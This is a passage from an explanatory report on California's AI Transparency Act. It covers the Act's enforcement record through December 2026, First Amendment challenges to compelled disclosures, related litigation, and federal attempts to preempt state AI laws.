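If a city attorney first sues a company in October over a label missing in August, the company doesn't get this protection, but it has a reasonable argument under general California law. Repealing a penalty usually ends cases that depend on it unless the Legislature preserves them. The city attorney could answer that the Legislature repealed only the label duty, not the penalty. The company has the stronger argument, since the Legislature is unlikely to have wanted to give later suits a better chance than earlier ones.

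### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a lawsuit under the Act, before or after SB 1000. There is also no sign that the attorney general has published guidance on the Act or opened the channel for reports about licensees.

The attorney general is willing to sue large AI companies. The California Attorney General's Office announced a suit in November accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The announcement's summary concerns cybersecurity incidents and doesn't mention hidden marks or checking tools.

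Four months is a short time to investigate and sue a company, so the lack of cases doesn't prove that officials are ignoring the Act. But they don't seem to have planned a major enforcement effort. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's April analysis, the state's Department of Justice expected no significant cost from SB 1000.

The penalties may also be too small to attract much attention. If the Act covered all seven companies where Indicator and WITNESS found no dedicated checking tool in August, and none of them had one during the first 59 days, they would owe about $2.1 million in total. A government office might consider a warning letter a better use of its time.

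### When the government can require factual statements

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The government then has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary, and it often loses.

Courts are more lenient about laws that require businesses to disclose facts. The leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), concerned a lawyer whose advertisement promised no legal fees to clients who lost but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under the resulting test, courts generally uphold a required statement about a company's goods or services if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related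 to a legitimate purpose such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome.

California has lost under this test before. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient standard to a notice that pregnancy clinics had to post about state services, including abortion. The notice described services the clinics didn't provide, and its subject was controversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court treated those reports as opinions on contested subjects.

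### The election and training-data cases

AB 2839 restricted deceptive AI-altered election material and required a prominent label on satire. Christopher Kohls challenged it over his parody video of Kamala Harris, which used a cloned voice and was shared by Elon Musk in July 2024. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, noting that a label of the required size would have filled the entire screen in Kohls's video. He struck the law down on free-speech grounds in August 2025.

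AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. Mendez rejected it that same month because he found that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that generally stops states from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. In June 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described both laws as blocked.

The state has done better so far with AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. The AI company xAI sued over the law in December 2025. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a district court refused to suspend it, and xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in spring 2026. The refusal isn't a final ruling that AB 2013 is constitutional, but this is the closest of the three cases to the AI Transparency Act's marking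 rules because it concerns facts that an AI company must disclose about its own product.

### Free-speech arguments about hidden marks

People can agree on the five facts in Heron's mark on the ferry picture whatever they think of AI. The mark takes up no visible space, so it can't obscure the picture as AB 2839's label would have. Heron also applies the same kind of mark whatever the subject, whether it's a cartoon of a governor or a bowl of fruit. These are strong arguments for applying the lenient test, and the marking rule would probably pass it.

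Heron could reply that the lenient test doesn't apply. *Zauderer* concerned an advertisement, while many of Heron's pictures are art, jokes or political comment. When a cartoonist uses Heron to draw the governor, the state makes Heron attach a statement to the cartoonist's work. The cartoonist may also want to stay anonymous, and the Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets. The mark contains no name, but its time and identifier might help someone with access to Heron's records trace the account.

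A challenger would quote the Assembly committee's staff analysis, in which staff called AI-made content "fake". But a court would care more about the mark, which doesn't contain that word.

The cartoonist's argument is weaker in practice because the Act doesn't stop users from removing marks. Someone who objects to the statement can post a screenshot instead. But if a court applied strict scrutiny, the state would have trouble showing that the rule restricts speech no more than necessary. Heron could ask why every honest user's picture needs a mark when a liar can legally delete it, and why the Act exempts realistic video games.

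The platform duties that start in January are more open to legal challenge than the marking rule. Pelican, the imaginary social network, will have to display information about other people's posts. It could argue that this interferes with its editorial choices and that Section 230 blocks the duty, as it blocked AB 2655. But Pelican doesn't have to remove posts or decide whether they are deceptive. AB 2713 lets it report only what the data in a file shows, which is much easier to defend as a factual statement than a judgment about an election video would be.

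### Borders and vague words

In its Colorado lawsuit, xAI also argued that the state's law on AI discrimination was too vague and unlawfully burdened interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block. Companies could make the same arguments against California.

A company in Lisbon would argue that California is regulating software made and mostly used elsewhere. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on the treatment of pigs, which affected farmers in other states selling pork there. The argument is also weaker because the AI Transparency Act treats companies inside and outside California alike.

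Vagueness is a more natural complaint, since the Act doesn't define "publicly accessible" or "extraordinarily difficult to remove." But courts tolerate a fair amount of uncertainty in civil rules for businesses. A hobbyist whose test version has 40 users would probably do better to argue that the Act doesn't cover that version than to ask a judge to strike down the whole definition.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

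President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Congress has since considered several ways of overriding them.

| Federal action | Effect on state laws | Names the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Tells federal agencies to challenge and discourage them | No |
| Justice Department's Colorado case, April 2026 | Asks a court to strike down Colorado's AI discrimination law | No |
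| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on certain state AI laws | Not in published summaries |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws | Not in published summaries |

ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that state AI laws remain enforceable despite President Trump's executive order unless a court or Congress acts. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. It also threatened to withhold some federal funding.

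*New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department had to look for state laws requiring disclosures that could violate the First Amendment, a description that closely fits California's Act. The department also had to look for laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, but that description fits the Act poorly because viewers can't see the mark it requires.

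The order names only one state law, Colorado's. A leaked draft had also criticized California, according to DLA Piper (2025), but for its law on the most advanced AI models. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* treats it as an open question whether the Commerce Department's list would include laws on watermarks and provenance.

It is unclear what happened to that list. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported in April only that it had been due on March 11. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026) says it came out that day and criticized Colorado's law and SB 53, California's law on advanced models, but a wiki is weak evidence for this. No reliable account puts the AI Transparency Act on the list.

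Even if a law is on the list, the Justice Department would still have to sue and persuade a court to block it, as Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains. The department's intervention in the Colorado case appears to be its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). That case wouldn't help much against California. The department argued that Colorado's law compels discrimination based on race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), but a hidden mark doesn't sort people by any of these.

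Congress could override the Act more quickly than a court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The proposal would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

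A lawsuit could test whether that phrase covers the Act. Heron could point out that the Act applies to whoever "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system, and that some watermarks have to be trained into a model. California would answer that the Act regulates the pictures a finished system produces, and that most companies add marks afterward with separate software. California's reading seems better. The duties of social networks and camera makers would be even safer from this challenge, because they apply whether or not those companies develop AI models.

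The Senate draft could be a greater threat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal that would make AI companies responsible for taking care to avoid harm, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the final wording covered state AI laws in general, it could override California's marking rules even though the bill is mainly about dangerous models.

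Neither draft appears to have passed by early December 2026. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that Congress had already stalled in June while states kept legislating. A company that stops marking its pictures in the hope that Congress will override the Act therefore risks penalties of $5,000 a day, since a federal bill may never pass or may not cover the Act.
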